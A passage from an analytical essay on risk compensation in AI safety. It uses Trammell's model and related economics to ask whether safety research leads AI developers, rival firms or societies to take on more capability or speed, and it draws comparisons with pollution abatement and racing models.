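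Trammell uses the number of crashes for the first half of this history and the risk per flight for the second. The number of crashes rose as flying spread, but the risk per flight probably didn't, since the prototypes were so dangerous. C includes how widely people use the technology, so the right measure for the whole history is the total number of crashes. As with the database firm's extra fleets, that total can rise while each flight gets safer. The first half of the example is convincing, but the second needs a count of crashes, which Trammell doesn't give. It also needs a limit on how much people want to fly, since cautious pilots alone don't stop the total from growing.

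Trammell's second case is a thought experiment about heroin, a technology still at the top of the valley's near side. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. The total enjoyment people get from it is therefore only a small fraction of what a harmless version would provide. Heroin also kills fewer people than alcohol. Trammell expects that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now.

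The arithmetic holds if people would choose safe heroin over alcohol, but danger isn't the only thing that limits heroin use. The drug is also illegal in most places, and a safer version would not automatically become legal. Many of the new users would presumably be people who now drink, and if they drank less, some of the new heroin deaths would replace alcohol deaths. Total deaths would rise only if the additional drug use killed more people than the safer heroin saved among existing users. That could easily happen, but comparing only heroin deaths overstates the case for it.

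Both examples fit the idea that compensation is strongest where fear limits use the most. Trammell makes the same point about stock-car racing, where a little extra speed can win the race. None of these examples measures how far AI developers are from their own limit.

### When the developer misjudges the risk

Trammell initially assumes that the developer knows how dangerous its system is. Many safety researchers think that the large AI companies don't know this. How a developer's mistake affects the model's conclusions depends on what the developer is mistaken about.

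Suppose the developer always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and no cap on capability, survival is 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.15 at S = 10, compared with 0.61 and 0.41 for a well-informed developer. The mistake makes survival much less likely, but survival falls as S rises in both cases. When k = 0, survival is 0.14 for every S, so the added capability still fully offsets the added safety work.

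The result changes if the developer misjudges how much *additional* safety work helps. In this model, safety work does the most good when the developer underestimates it. Suppose k is zero and the developer believes that the hazard is C/S², when it is really C/S, so it sets C = S². When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer quadruples capability from 4 to 16, and survival drops from 0.14 to 0.02. A developer that underrates progress, believing that the hazard is C/√S, raises capability by only 41% after the same doubling, and its survival improves from 0.49 to 0.61.

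Safety researchers have worried about the opposite error. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what goes on inside a model, warns in an assessment of its own possible effects on safety that people may become less concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. This may encourage companies or countries to race harder. *Safetywashing* (2024) advises developers not to claim improved safety unless they have made "differential progress". If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a better score may not show whether the risk has fallen at a given level of capability. A developer that treats the score as safety progress could speed up in response to a gain that never happened.

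This kind of error may be worse in AI than in most industries. Engineers who overrate a new brake soon see the accidents and revise their opinion. AI developers understand their systems less well, and the disaster that matters most might happen only once. Research that fixes visible failures could therefore reduce perceived risk much more than actual risk. This is a reason to expect large compensation, but it isn't a measurement.

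One commenter objected to how the model explains the disagreement between developers and safety researchers, arguing that the two groups want much the same things from AI and differ mainly in how dangerous they think it is. Trammell agreed that beliefs could well be the larger source of disagreement, but not that preferences are identical. He expects people who care mostly about great achievements in the next few decades to be more likely to work on capabilities, and people who care about the very long run to be more likely to work on safety. The size of the compensation depends less on which group is right about the present level of risk than on whether the developer is right about how quickly research is reducing it.

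### How freely the developer can respond

The order of events in the model allows as much risk compensation as possible, because outsiders finish their safety work before the developer chooses C. Trammell contrasts this with a case where the developer chooses first. Capability is then already fixed when outsiders add their safety work, so the work can only help. He also leaves out the developer's own safety work to separate risk compensation from crowding out.

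Real cases fall somewhere between the two orders because a developer takes time to respond. If S rises from 2 to 4 while capability stays at 1, the probability of survival rises to 0.78. It falls to 0.47 only after the developer has built the more capable system. Trammell gives this delay as one reason why safety measures usually seem to work when people study them. The delay also makes long-run compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no change in AI development a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's eventual effect.

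A regulator could also limit the response. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company whose regulator limits how late each new level of capability may arrive and how much service customers may lose. In one version, the company moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, while capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In an illustrative scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Risk compensation does not occur because the plan fixes the pace of capability, which Trammell's developer is free to change.

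Critics of this argument point out that engineers in most fields have not worried much about risk compensation, and their work has still made people safer. If the argument showed that AI safety research was harmful, it would seem to show the same about much successful engineering. This is a good reason to doubt that compensation usually cancels the entire safety gain, but a weaker reason to dismiss compensation in AI, because a mature industry may be near the limit of its performance while a new one is not.

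The most direct objection is that even if the model is sound, it doesn't describe AI developers. A commenter on the post argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that fear of disaster makes developers achieve much less than they otherwise would. The commenter didn't see this happening and thought it might never happen. Developers might instead go as fast as they can until they succeed or cause a catastrophe. They would then already be at the cap, so safety work would reduce risk without leading them to go faster.

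Trammell largely agreed about the present. He had never claimed that compensation was a large effect in AI, and he thought that safety concerns were not yet holding capability far below its maximum. But he saw a good chance that this would change. If a developer could build a system that offered something close to utopia but carried a large risk of disaster, the developer might be afraid enough to stay well below the capability it wanted, and cheaper safety would then have a much stronger effect. Whether developers were already showing such restraint in 2026 is an empirical question. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed that September, isn't evidence that they were, because, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes, it sets no limit on speed.

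A developer may also show no restraint because it underestimates the danger. In the capped example, with k = 1 and C no higher than 3, a developer that believes S is twice its true value is already at the cap when S is 2. Its chance of survival is 0.22, rising to 0.47 when S is 4. Over the same range, a well-informed developer's chance falls from 0.61 to 0.47. The well-informed developer is never less safe than the misinformed one, even though more safety work lowers its chance of survival and raises the other's. Convincing the misinformed developer of the real risk at S = 2 would raise its chance of survival by 38 percentage points, but it would then have some caution that it could relax later.

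The commenter added that much technical safety research does this kind of convincing. It helps people agree on how large the risks are and how much each safeguard reduces them, so one unusually optimistic developer is less likely to press ahead while the others hold back. In the model, an increase in S makes a given system safer, whereas a test that reveals a danger changes what the developer believes about the system. Trammell welcomed the comment and replied that if most safety research works like such a test, concern about risk compensation is a reason to keep it that way.

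## When higher performance raises the demand for safety

In Trammell's basic model the payoff is C + k, so the tenth unit of capability adds as much as the first. People don't usually value consumption this way. An extra $1,000 matters much less to a millionaire than to someone struggling to pay the rent, but the millionaire has at least as much reason to stay alive. A developer with preferences like these would use much of the benefit of a safety advance to lower risk rather than to raise capability.

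Economists call something a luxury if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) showed that safety can be a luxury for a whole society. Under standard assumptions, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, and a society may then want its consumption to grow much more slowly than it could. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that in the more sophisticated version of Jones's model, growth is still valuable, but less so than safety, and the two compete for the same inventors.

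### How quickly consumption loses its value

The argument depends on a number called γ, which measures the curvature of utility (not of the frontier). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2, and to 1/2^γ in general. A common formula for the utility of consuming C is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or ln C if γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, so a person who consumes 1 is indifferent between living and dying.

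Enough consumption can raise utility to any level if γ is 1 or less, but utility has a ceiling if γ is more than 1. At γ = 2, for example, utility is 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1. Someone who consumes 10 already has a utility of 0.9, so even infinite wealth would not be worth more than a 10% chance of death.

Suppose a developer has the payoff 1 − 1/C and, as in Trammell's model, survives with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. Setting the derivative of ln(1 − 1/C) − C/S to zero gives C(C − 1) = S. The chosen hazard, C/S, is then 1/(C − 1).

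| Safety work S | Performance C | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Safety work now raises the chance of survival. The developer still offsets part of the gain by raising performance; survival at S = 20 would have been 0.90 if performance had stayed at 2. It doesn't offset all of the gain because the elasticity of its payoff, which determines the hazard it chooses, falls from 1 to 0.1 as performance rises from 2 to 11.

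### Capability research that acts like safety research

In this model, research that only improves performance can have exactly the same effect. Suppose the developer runs its system for x hours. Each hour produces A units of performance and adds 1/S to the hazard. Performance is C = A·x, so the hazard is

x/S = C/(A·S).

A and S appear only as a product, so multiplying A by ten has the same effect as multiplying S by ten. At A = 1 and S = 2, the developer runs the system for two hours and survives with probability 0.37. If A rises to 10, the developer gets a performance of 5 from half an hour of operation and survives with probability 0.78. The risk per hour hasn't changed, but performance and survival are the same as if S had risen from 2 to 20.

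The equivalence comes from the hazard formula, so it would also hold for a developer with the payoff C + k. If k were positive, a higher A would lower that developer's chance of survival, just as a higher S does.

The assumption that a better system is no more dangerous per hour may not hold for AI, because the abilities that make a system useful may also make it harder to control. If a system ten times as productive also carried ten times the hazard per hour, the hazard would again be C/S, and the improvement would not change the level of safety that developers choose.

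### How much risk a society would accept

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies the idea to AI. Its social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare, decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might cause human extinction. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio is the inverse of the elasticity. The planner should run the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction.

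If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio has to rise from 6 to 10. With γ = 1, the ratio rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow about 55-fold (e^4). That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the planner accepts only a 2% risk.

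Jones reports results for yearly risks of 2% and 1%. The other rows below apply his formula to lower risks to show what would happen if safety research kept improving the technology.

| Yearly risk | Total risk accepted, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

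The γ = 1 column is Trammell's model in another form. Steady growth adds the same amount to the logarithm of consumption every year, so the payoff is C + k with k = 6. Safety progress therefore always raises total risk once the planner uses the AI. With γ = 2 or 3, safety progress raises total risk at first and then lowers it.

Diminishing returns to consumption therefore don't rule out more than full risk compensation. At a yearly risk of 2% the planner doesn't use the AI, so making it safer can only add risk at first. The developer with the payoff 1 − 1/C never goes through this stage. It takes enormous risks from the start, because for it consuming less than 1 is worse than death. Most people in rich countries are more like Jones's planner, because their lives are already worth living before the technology arrives.

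Higher performance can also bring benefits other than extra consumption. In a second model, Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. With γ = 2, it is 4.9%. Even an AI that made consumption infinite at once would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if the 10% growth came with medical advances that halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't diminish in value as extra consumption does. A developer that expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore have a high γ and still take large risks.

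### Growth over a longer period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society's choices over time. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides how much of that potential consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the yearly hazard rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It resembles the pattern in models where pollution rises and then falls as an economy grows.

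If γ is more than 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the society to have some chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. If γ is 1 or less, such a catastrophe is eventually certain, because the hazard either approaches zero too slowly (when γ is exactly 1) or levels off above zero (when γ is less than 1).

In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, described there as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the society has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the society would skip ten years of risk. Some of the other values were chosen to make the graph clear, so these numbers are not a forecast.

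The simulation also shows when capability research has the same effect as safety research. Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, doubling the technology level lowers the chosen hazard by 13%, if the value of the future stays the same. A safety advance that halves the hazard under every policy lowers it by the same amount. Well before that point, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard, while the safety advance halves it, because a planner who isn't yet giving up anything for safety has no reason to respond to either change.

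*Summary: High risk, low reward* describes an objection to a 2020 version of the model, which tied risk to consumption. The objection is that new technology plausibly drives the worst risks, and without the link to consumption the model gave little reason to expect those risks to fall. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend on technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers the objection. That answer depends on the assumption that a society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety, which for AI requires that there are safeguards to buy.

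In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This conclusion is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't imply that speeding up AI alone would be safe. In the 2024 version, they find that acceleration can raise risk when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them.

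### From a society to a firm

The planner in these models counts every death as a loss and values each dollar less than the one before. An AI company has no obvious reason to do either. If its shareholders are diversified, each has only a small part of their savings in the company. Its profits then hardly change how rich they are, so they value its second billion dollars of profit about as much as its first.

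If a company's profit is proportional to C and a disaster would wipe out that profit, the company is Trammell's k = 0 developer, whose survival probability stays at 0.37. At S = 110, a planner with the payoff 1 − 1/C would choose a survival probability of 0.90. The company would choose the same only if its profits levelled off in the same way, for example because customers ran out of work for its systems. Profits could level off whether or not anyone had become more concerned about survival.

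A company also doesn't bear most of the harm from deaths it might cause. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because the benefits go to the whole world and future generations. So even if the public becomes rich enough to want much more safety, something still has to make the company provide it.

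Reputation might make safety a luxury for a company. A company that caused a disaster could lose customers in its other businesses, and richer customers may insist on safer suppliers, at least for dangers they can see. But a fixed loss, however large, works like a positive k, so the company still becomes less safe as S rises. If the loss grows in proportion to performance and equals the profit at stake, the company chooses a survival probability of 0.73 at every S. For survival to keep rising, the loss must grow faster than profit. The same is true of legal liability.

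Demand for safety comes more directly from staff, because they could die in the disaster themselves. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times the US average values a year of life at 69 years of their own consumption. They would accept a yearly risk of death of at most 0.14% in exchange for 10% more consumption a year, compared with 1.7% for the average person. Well-paid AI researchers should therefore be hard to persuade to take large risks for more money. But a researcher can't escape the danger by resigning, as a miner can, because the disaster would kill everyone. They would lose their salary and barely change their own chance of survival, unless enough colleagues also left to slow the company down.

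The owners would die too, and diversification gives them a reason for caution, because one company's success adds little to their wealth. Suppose success would make a shareholder 1% richer. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the shareholder should accept at most about a 0.17% chance of dying for that gain. A typical shareholder would therefore want the company to be far more careful than a manager who looks only at profit would be. But selling the shares doesn't protect the shareholder, and managers are unlikely to learn about the danger from the share price, since no other investment would pay out after extinction either.

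A founder who controls the company can act on such a preference, and is usually rich enough to have a strong one. I think this is the best case for applying the argument to a firm, but it assumes that the founder mainly wants consumption. As a founder gains more power or a bigger place in history, the value of gaining more may not fall as quickly as it does for consumption, and a founder who hopes that AI will lengthen their life has a reason to accept much more risk. The founder may also expect a rival to build the system anyway. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft that adds the wealth effect to a model of a race, finds that competitors whose consumption grows as they race eventually become rich enough to stop, but that the outcome is often still inefficient.

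## Innovations that help only part of the frontier

The safety advances in the last two sections lowered a developer's hazard by the same proportion at every level of performance. Real methods often help at only some levels. Some work only when a system runs slowly, and others matter only when it runs fast. Two methods can therefore do equally well in a test but have opposite effects on the safety that developers choose.

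The database firm again has a yearly hazard of 0.02 times the square of its speed, and other business worth 10,500 daily tasks that a disaster would also destroy. Its best speed is 2,000 tasks a day. The table shows the effect of each of three hypothetical methods. A backup service halves the hazard at speeds up to 2,000 tasks a day, but it can't keep up with more, so it does nothing at higher speeds. A monitor halves the hazard at every speed. A traffic controller, which stops busy agents from overwriting one another's changes, halves only the hazard that the firm adds by going beyond 2,000 tasks a day.

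| Method | Hazard at 2,000 | Hazard at 3,000 | Chosen speed | Chosen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2,000 | 92.3% |
| Backup service | 0.04 | 0.18 | 2,000 | 96.1% |
| Monitor | 0.04 | 0.09 | 3,560 | 88.1% |
| Traffic controller | 0.08 | 0.13 | 3,560 | 84.7% |

The backup service and the monitor both halve the hazard at the firm's original speed, so a trial at that speed would not distinguish them. But the firm ends up safer with the backup service and less safe with the monitor. It chooses its speed based on how much hazard the next task adds. Above 2,000 tasks, the monitor and the traffic controller both halve that added hazard, so the firm picks the same speed with either. A method that removed a fixed amount of hazard, the same at 2,000 tasks as at 4,000, would not change the firm's speed, and the whole gain would go to safety.

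### Cheaper survival and cheaper capability

Trammell describes this difference in terms of prices. The price of survival is the capability a developer gives up for a little more survival. With its old methods, the firm removes 0.10 of hazard by slowing from 3,000 tasks a day to 2,000, so it gives up 100 daily tasks for each 0.01 of hazard removed. With the backup service, the same slowdown removes 0.14, so the firm gives up about 71 tasks per 0.01. With the monitor or the traffic controller, it removes only 0.05, and the firm gives up 200 tasks per 0.01. The backup service therefore lowers the price of survival, while the other two methods raise it and so lower the price of capability.

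When survival requires giving up less performance, a developer may even choose to slow down. Suppose a second firm has other business worth only about 5,300 daily tasks, so it runs at 3,000 tasks a day with 83.5% safety. Once the backup service exists, the firm's best choice is to drop to 2,000 tasks a day, where safety is 96.1%. Most of the fall in its hazard comes from the lower speed.

Trammell advises people who want to maximise the chance of survival to prefer, other things being equal, work that reduces how much performance a developer must give up for each increase in that chance. Ideally, they would make a moderately capable system much safer if the developer was going to deploy it anyway, without doing the same for a more capable system that the developer was holding back out of fear. Near the performance boundary, where risk compensation is weak, he expects safety work to have this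 effect anyway.

He also thinks the choice should depend on how much the people in charge value life without the technology. If Americans value it more than Chinese people do because Americans are richer, then work that makes capability easier to achieve should cause more risk compensation when applied to American systems. Work that makes survival easier to achieve should do more good there, because developers with more to lose are more willing to give up capability for survival.

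Trammell qualifies this advice by noting that there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, developers may already be doing more safety work on systems they are about to deploy, so outside work on those systems is more likely to crowd out their own. The advice also assumes that developers will remain too afraid to deploy the dangerous system. If a less cautious developer deploys it anyway, a method that works only on moderately capable systems won't help.

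### When halving the risk doubles the cost of restraint

Environmental economists have studied the same problem in terms of *marginal abatement cost*, which is what a firm gives up to reduce its emissions by one more unit. Whether innovation lowers this cost at every level of emissions depends on how the firm reduces its emissions, though many of these economists assumed that it always does.

Suppose a firm sells its output for $10 a unit, and each unit carries 0.02 units of hazard. If accidents are small enough to happen repeatedly, one unit of hazard means one accident on average. To prevent an accident by slowing down, the firm must give up 50 units of output, worth $500. If an innovation then halves the hazard per unit of output, each unit given up prevents half as much hazard, so the firm must give up 100 units, worth $1,000, to prevent an accident.

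The firm is still better off with the innovation. Suppose it can sell at most 1,000 units a year. At that output, it has 20 accidents a year with the old technology and 10 with the new one. If a regulator allows only five, the firm has to cut output to 250 units with the old technology, losing $7,500, but only to 500 with the new one, losing $5,000. The total cost of meeting the limit falls even though the last accident costs twice as much to prevent. If the regulator allowed 15 accidents, the firm could meet the limit at full output with the new technology, and the marginal cost of preventing an accident would drop from $500 to zero.

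Now suppose there is no regulator, but each accident costs the firm $700. With the old technology, preventing an accident costs $500, so the firm stays out of the business and has no accidents. With the new one, it produces all 1,000 units and has 10 accidents, so the innovation makes it less safe. A less careful firm, which loses only $300 per accident, produces 1,000 units with either technology. The innovation makes that firm safer, cutting its accidents from 20 to 10.

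Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe (2008), in *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve*, prove a more general version of this result. Their firm uses capital and energy, takes market prices as given and emits pollution in proportion to the energy it uses. Its marginal abatement cost is

a × (value of the output from one more unit of energy − price of energy),

where a is the amount of energy it can use per unit of emissions. A cleaner technology raises a, which has two opposing effects. The firm can use more energy within the same emissions limit, so the last unit of energy is worth less to it. But cutting emissions by one unit now means giving up more energy. Under a tight limit the second effect is larger and the marginal cost rises. Under a lax limit the first is larger and the marginal cost falls.

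The proof assumes that energy has diminishing returns and that the first bit of energy is extremely valuable. The old and new cost curves cross exactly once with one standard production function (Cobb–Douglas), but may cross several times with others. *Does Technological Innovation Really Reduce Marginal Abatement Costs?* (Bauman, Lee and Seeley, 2008) reached similar results with a simpler, one-input model.

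An innovation that only raises productivity can also make restraint more expensive. If each unit of output became worth $12 and its hazard stayed at 0.02, preventing an accident by slowing down would cost $600. Amir and colleagues find that such an innovation raises the marginal abatement cost whenever a tighter emissions limit would make the firm produce less. Without regulation, a firm may still adopt the innovation because it raises profit, but it would have no reason to adopt a technology that is only cleaner. Similarly, a developer with no fear of disaster would gain nothing from a method that is only safer.

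### Add-on devices

A firm can also clean up pollution after producing it, for example by fitting a scrubber to a chimney. Suppose the firm in the $500 example can buy inspections that cost $400 per accident prevented and don't slow production. If each accident costs the firm $300, it buys no inspections. If an innovation then cuts the price to $200, the firm starts buying them. This innovation makes each further unit of safety cheaper, unlike the one that halved the hazard per unit of output.

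In the version of their model with an add-on device, Amir and colleagues show that innovation lowers the marginal abatement cost at every emissions limit, even when the firm can change its output. The firm also generates more pollution before cleaning, because using energy has become cheaper. Similarly, a firm that uses inspections to prevent accidents comes to rely on them more. If the inspections stopped working and nobody noticed, a firm that had expanded because of them would have more accidents than it had before it bought any.

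The result requires the device to become cheaper by the same proportion at every level of cleaning. Amir and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Dry scrubbers remove about 80–90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide, while wet scrubbers remove more than 95% but are more expensive. Suppose a dry scrubber removes 85 units of pollution for $100 and a wet one removes 96 for $166. The wet scrubber removes 11 more units for an extra $66, or $6 each. If only the dry scrubber's price falls, to $56, those 11 units cost an extra $110, or $10 each.

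The database firm could face the same choice. A cheap automatic test that catches most dangerous commands would lower the cost of basic safety, but it would also make a thorough review less worthwhile. The review would be worth paying for only if the few extra commands it caught were important enough.

### Evidence from power plants and factories

Empirical studies support both predictions to some extent. In *A nonparametric method to estimate a technical change effect*, Mekaroonreung and Johnson (2014) studied nitrogen oxide emissions from coal-fired boilers in the eastern United States. They estimate that technical change lowered the marginal abatement cost by 28.3% between 2000 and 2004 and by another 26.5% between 2004 and 2008. The marginal cost still rose overall, by 30% in the first period and 15% in the second, because plants cut their emissions further under tighter rules and installed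 more expensive equipment.

This is good evidence about add-on devices, but it doesn't test the $500 mechanism. To isolate technical change, Mekaroonreung and Johnson hold fuel burned and pollution emitted fixed and measure how much less abatement a plant needs, so their method excludes slowing down. Amir and colleagues note that innovation would generally lower the marginal cost if the firm couldn't change its output or mix of inputs.

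In *Technological progress and carbon price formation*, Baudry and Faure (2021) come closer to testing the mechanism, because they measure the cost of cutting emissions by the revenue a plant gives up. They estimated frontiers between revenue and carbon dioxide emissions for 11 groups of plants in the European Union's carbon market from 2013 to 2017, then calculated how much each group would cut its emissions at a carbon price of €100 a tonne.

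In four of the groups, technological progress lowered the emissions plants would produce without a carbon policy. The cuts worth making at €100 shrank by 11% to 28% in those groups, which is consistent with the $500 example. In the other seven, progress raised both no-policy emissions and the cuts worth making. Three of those seven had become cleaner per unit of revenue, but growth in their output outweighed this.

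Pollution still fell, even though the cuts were smaller. In the dirtiest group of paper mills, the emissions that would occur without a policy fell by 46%. The cuts worth making at a carbon price of €100 averaged only about a fifth of emissions, so making them 28% smaller offset little of the gain. These figures are estimates from groups of 20 to 30 plants, at a carbon price far above the €4 to €7 that plants actually faced.

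The effect on restraint matters less if firms rarely reduce pollution by producing less. Amir and colleagues cite a study in which 98% of the reduction in nitrogen oxides came from lower emissions per unit of output and 2% from lower output. They accept that their results may therefore matter little in some industries. Carbon dioxide may be different, because *Quantile estimation of CO2 marginal abatement cost across emission-generating technologies* (2025) finds that in 2022, US coal plants could cut their CO2 emissions more cheaply by generating less electricity than by cutting inputs such as fuel.

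Coppens et al. (2024) found that the effect of technical change on optimal climate policy differs greatly depending on how a model represents that change. For AI, the corresponding question is how much of a developer's safety comes from add-ons, such as monitors, and how much from running its systems more slowly or deploying them later. The more a developer relies on such restraint, the more its caution could weaken after an innovation that halves the risk of everything it does.

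### How disasters differ from pollution

A power plant's operator can measure its emissions every day, but disasters are too rare for a developer to observe its hazard falling from 0.08 to 0.04. A regulator would therefore find it much harder to charge for each unit of hazard than for each tonne of carbon dioxide.

A disaster can also end a developer's whole business, so the developer has more to lose as its performance improves. A carbon price, by contrast, is the same however much a plant earns. At 2,000 tasks a day, the database firm would lose the equivalent of 12,500 daily tasks in a disaster. At the 3,560 it chooses with the monitor, it would lose 14,060, which makes it a little more cautious as it speeds up. Under a fixed charge of 12,500 tasks per unit of hazard, the firm would still choose 2,000 tasks a day without the monitor, but 4,000 with it. A model with a fixed charge, as in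 pollution economics, can therefore exaggerate risk compensation.

Finally, several developers may share the risk of a single disaster that would end everything. One developer's restraint then achieves much less if the others are likely to cause a catastrophe anyway, whereas a plant that cuts its emissions by a tonne leaves a tonne less in the air whatever other plants do. Suppose a developer can remove a hazard of 0.5 by not deploying its system. If nobody else creates any risk, this raises the chance of survival from 61% to 100%. If the other developers create a total hazard of 2, it raises the chance only from 8% to 14%. An innovation that makes the others safer therefore makes the developer's restraint more effective, as long as they don't use the innovation to go faster.

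## How rivalry changes the use of safety gains

When several firms race to build the same AI system, a disaster at any one of them may ruin them all. If all the firms adopt a new safety method, each can go faster at the same risk and expects its rivals to go faster too. The following example, with made-up numbers, shows how they could use the whole safety gain to increase speed.

Each of n firms picks a speed c. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of the total speed C, and the winner gets a fixed prize. With S units of safety work available to everyone, the probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S). Losers get nothing, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, so each firm maximises

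(c/C)·e^(−C/S).

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 1/c − 1/C = 1/S. If all the firms pick the same speed, C is n·c, and

c = S(n−1)/n.

The total speed is then S(n−1) and the total hazard is n−1. Doubling S therefore doubles every firm's speed and leaves the hazard unchanged. The probability of survival is 0.37 with two firms and 0.14 with three.

The firms don't even profit from the extra safety work. With two firms, each expects a payoff of 18% of the prize both before and after S doubles. If both had kept their old speeds, each would have expected 30%, but either could then have done slightly better by speeding up alone. In this example rivalry causes all the risk, because a single firm would win at any speed and could go as slowly as it liked.

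Having more to lose makes the firms safer, but it doesn't change how they respond to safety work. If a firm that avoids disaster keeps other business worth d times the prize, the total hazard is (n−1)/(1+nd). For two firms with d = 1, the probability of survival is 0.72 at every S. In Trammell's model, a lone developer with something to lose became less safe as S rose because its potential gain from the technology grew, whereas the prize here is fixed.

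The total hazard also stays the same if only one of two firms gets the new method. At S = 10, each firm runs at a speed of 5 and contributes a hazard of 0.5. If a private method quadruples S for one firm, that firm speeds up to 13.3 and contributes 0.33. Its rival, still using the old methods, speeds up to 6.7 and contributes 0.67. The firm with the better method is now safer and twice as likely to win, but the increase in its rival's hazard cancels out the reduction in its own.

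### Small gains and the performance boundary

These results change if the firms reach a performance boundary. The table shows what happens when no firm can go faster than 5.

| Safety work S | Speed, two firms | Survival, two firms | Speed, three firms | Survival, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.37 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.61 | 5 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.69 |

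Two firms gain no safety until they reach the boundary at S = 10. Three firms compete harder, so they reach it at S = 7.5. Safety work therefore starts to make them safer earlier, although they are less safe than two firms at every S.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern, and lets users set up two scenarios and compare them on a graph. In the scenario that Modeling Cooperation describes, early safety insights fail to make the competition safer, and total safety rises only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary. The group concludes that safety improvements may do the most good when companies are not safety-conscious, since such companies would already be at the boundary. When companies are holding back out of caution, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to make the outcome safer.

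Modeling Cooperation also mentions a case in which a safety improvement raises total risk. This can happen only if the improvement helps at every level of performance and the rule that determines the winner has a particular form. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice.

A safety improvement can raise total hazard when the odds of winning depend on the absolute gap between two firms' speeds. Suppose each firm has the database firm's yearly hazard, 0.02 times the square of its speed in thousands of tasks a day, and each extra thousand tasks raises its odds of winning by 17%. Both firms then choose 2,000 tasks a day, for a total hazard of 0.16. If a new method halves the hazard at every speed, both choose 4,000, and the total hazard doubles to 0.32. Under this rule, another hundred tasks a day improve a firm's chance of winning as much at 4,000 as at 2,000, so the firms have less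 reason to stop speeding up than they would if the winner depended on each firm's share of total speed, where the same hundred tasks help less as both firms speed up.

### The number of rivals

In the first example, more rivals meant more danger because every firm added to the hazard. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies a case where only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. The paper compares this case to the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, with each player choosing the power of its bomb.

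In Polborn's model, any player more careful than the most reckless one can loosen its restrictions without adding risk. All players therefore end up equally reckless in equilibrium, even if they value winning differently, and the player who values winning most sets the level. If the technically stronger player is nearly certain to win, the players may abandon restraint altogether, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

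The next table compares the two assumptions for firms that value the prize and avoiding the disaster equally. Survival again has the form e^(−C/S), but in the last column C is the highest speed any firm chooses instead of the total. That column gives the hazard in the safest equilibrium of Polborn's model.

| Firms | Hazard if every firm adds risk | Hazard if only the fastest matters |
|---|---|---|
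| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

With many rivals, a small increase in speed is less likely to decide the race, so each firm has less reason to take the risk. If the hazard depends only on the fastest firm, this effect can make a crowded race safer. Polborn calls two competitors the worst case, but his formula implies this only if winning is worth no more than avoiding the catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times as much, the hazard peaks at four competitors. In both columns, safety work that lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every speed does not change the hazard the firms choose.

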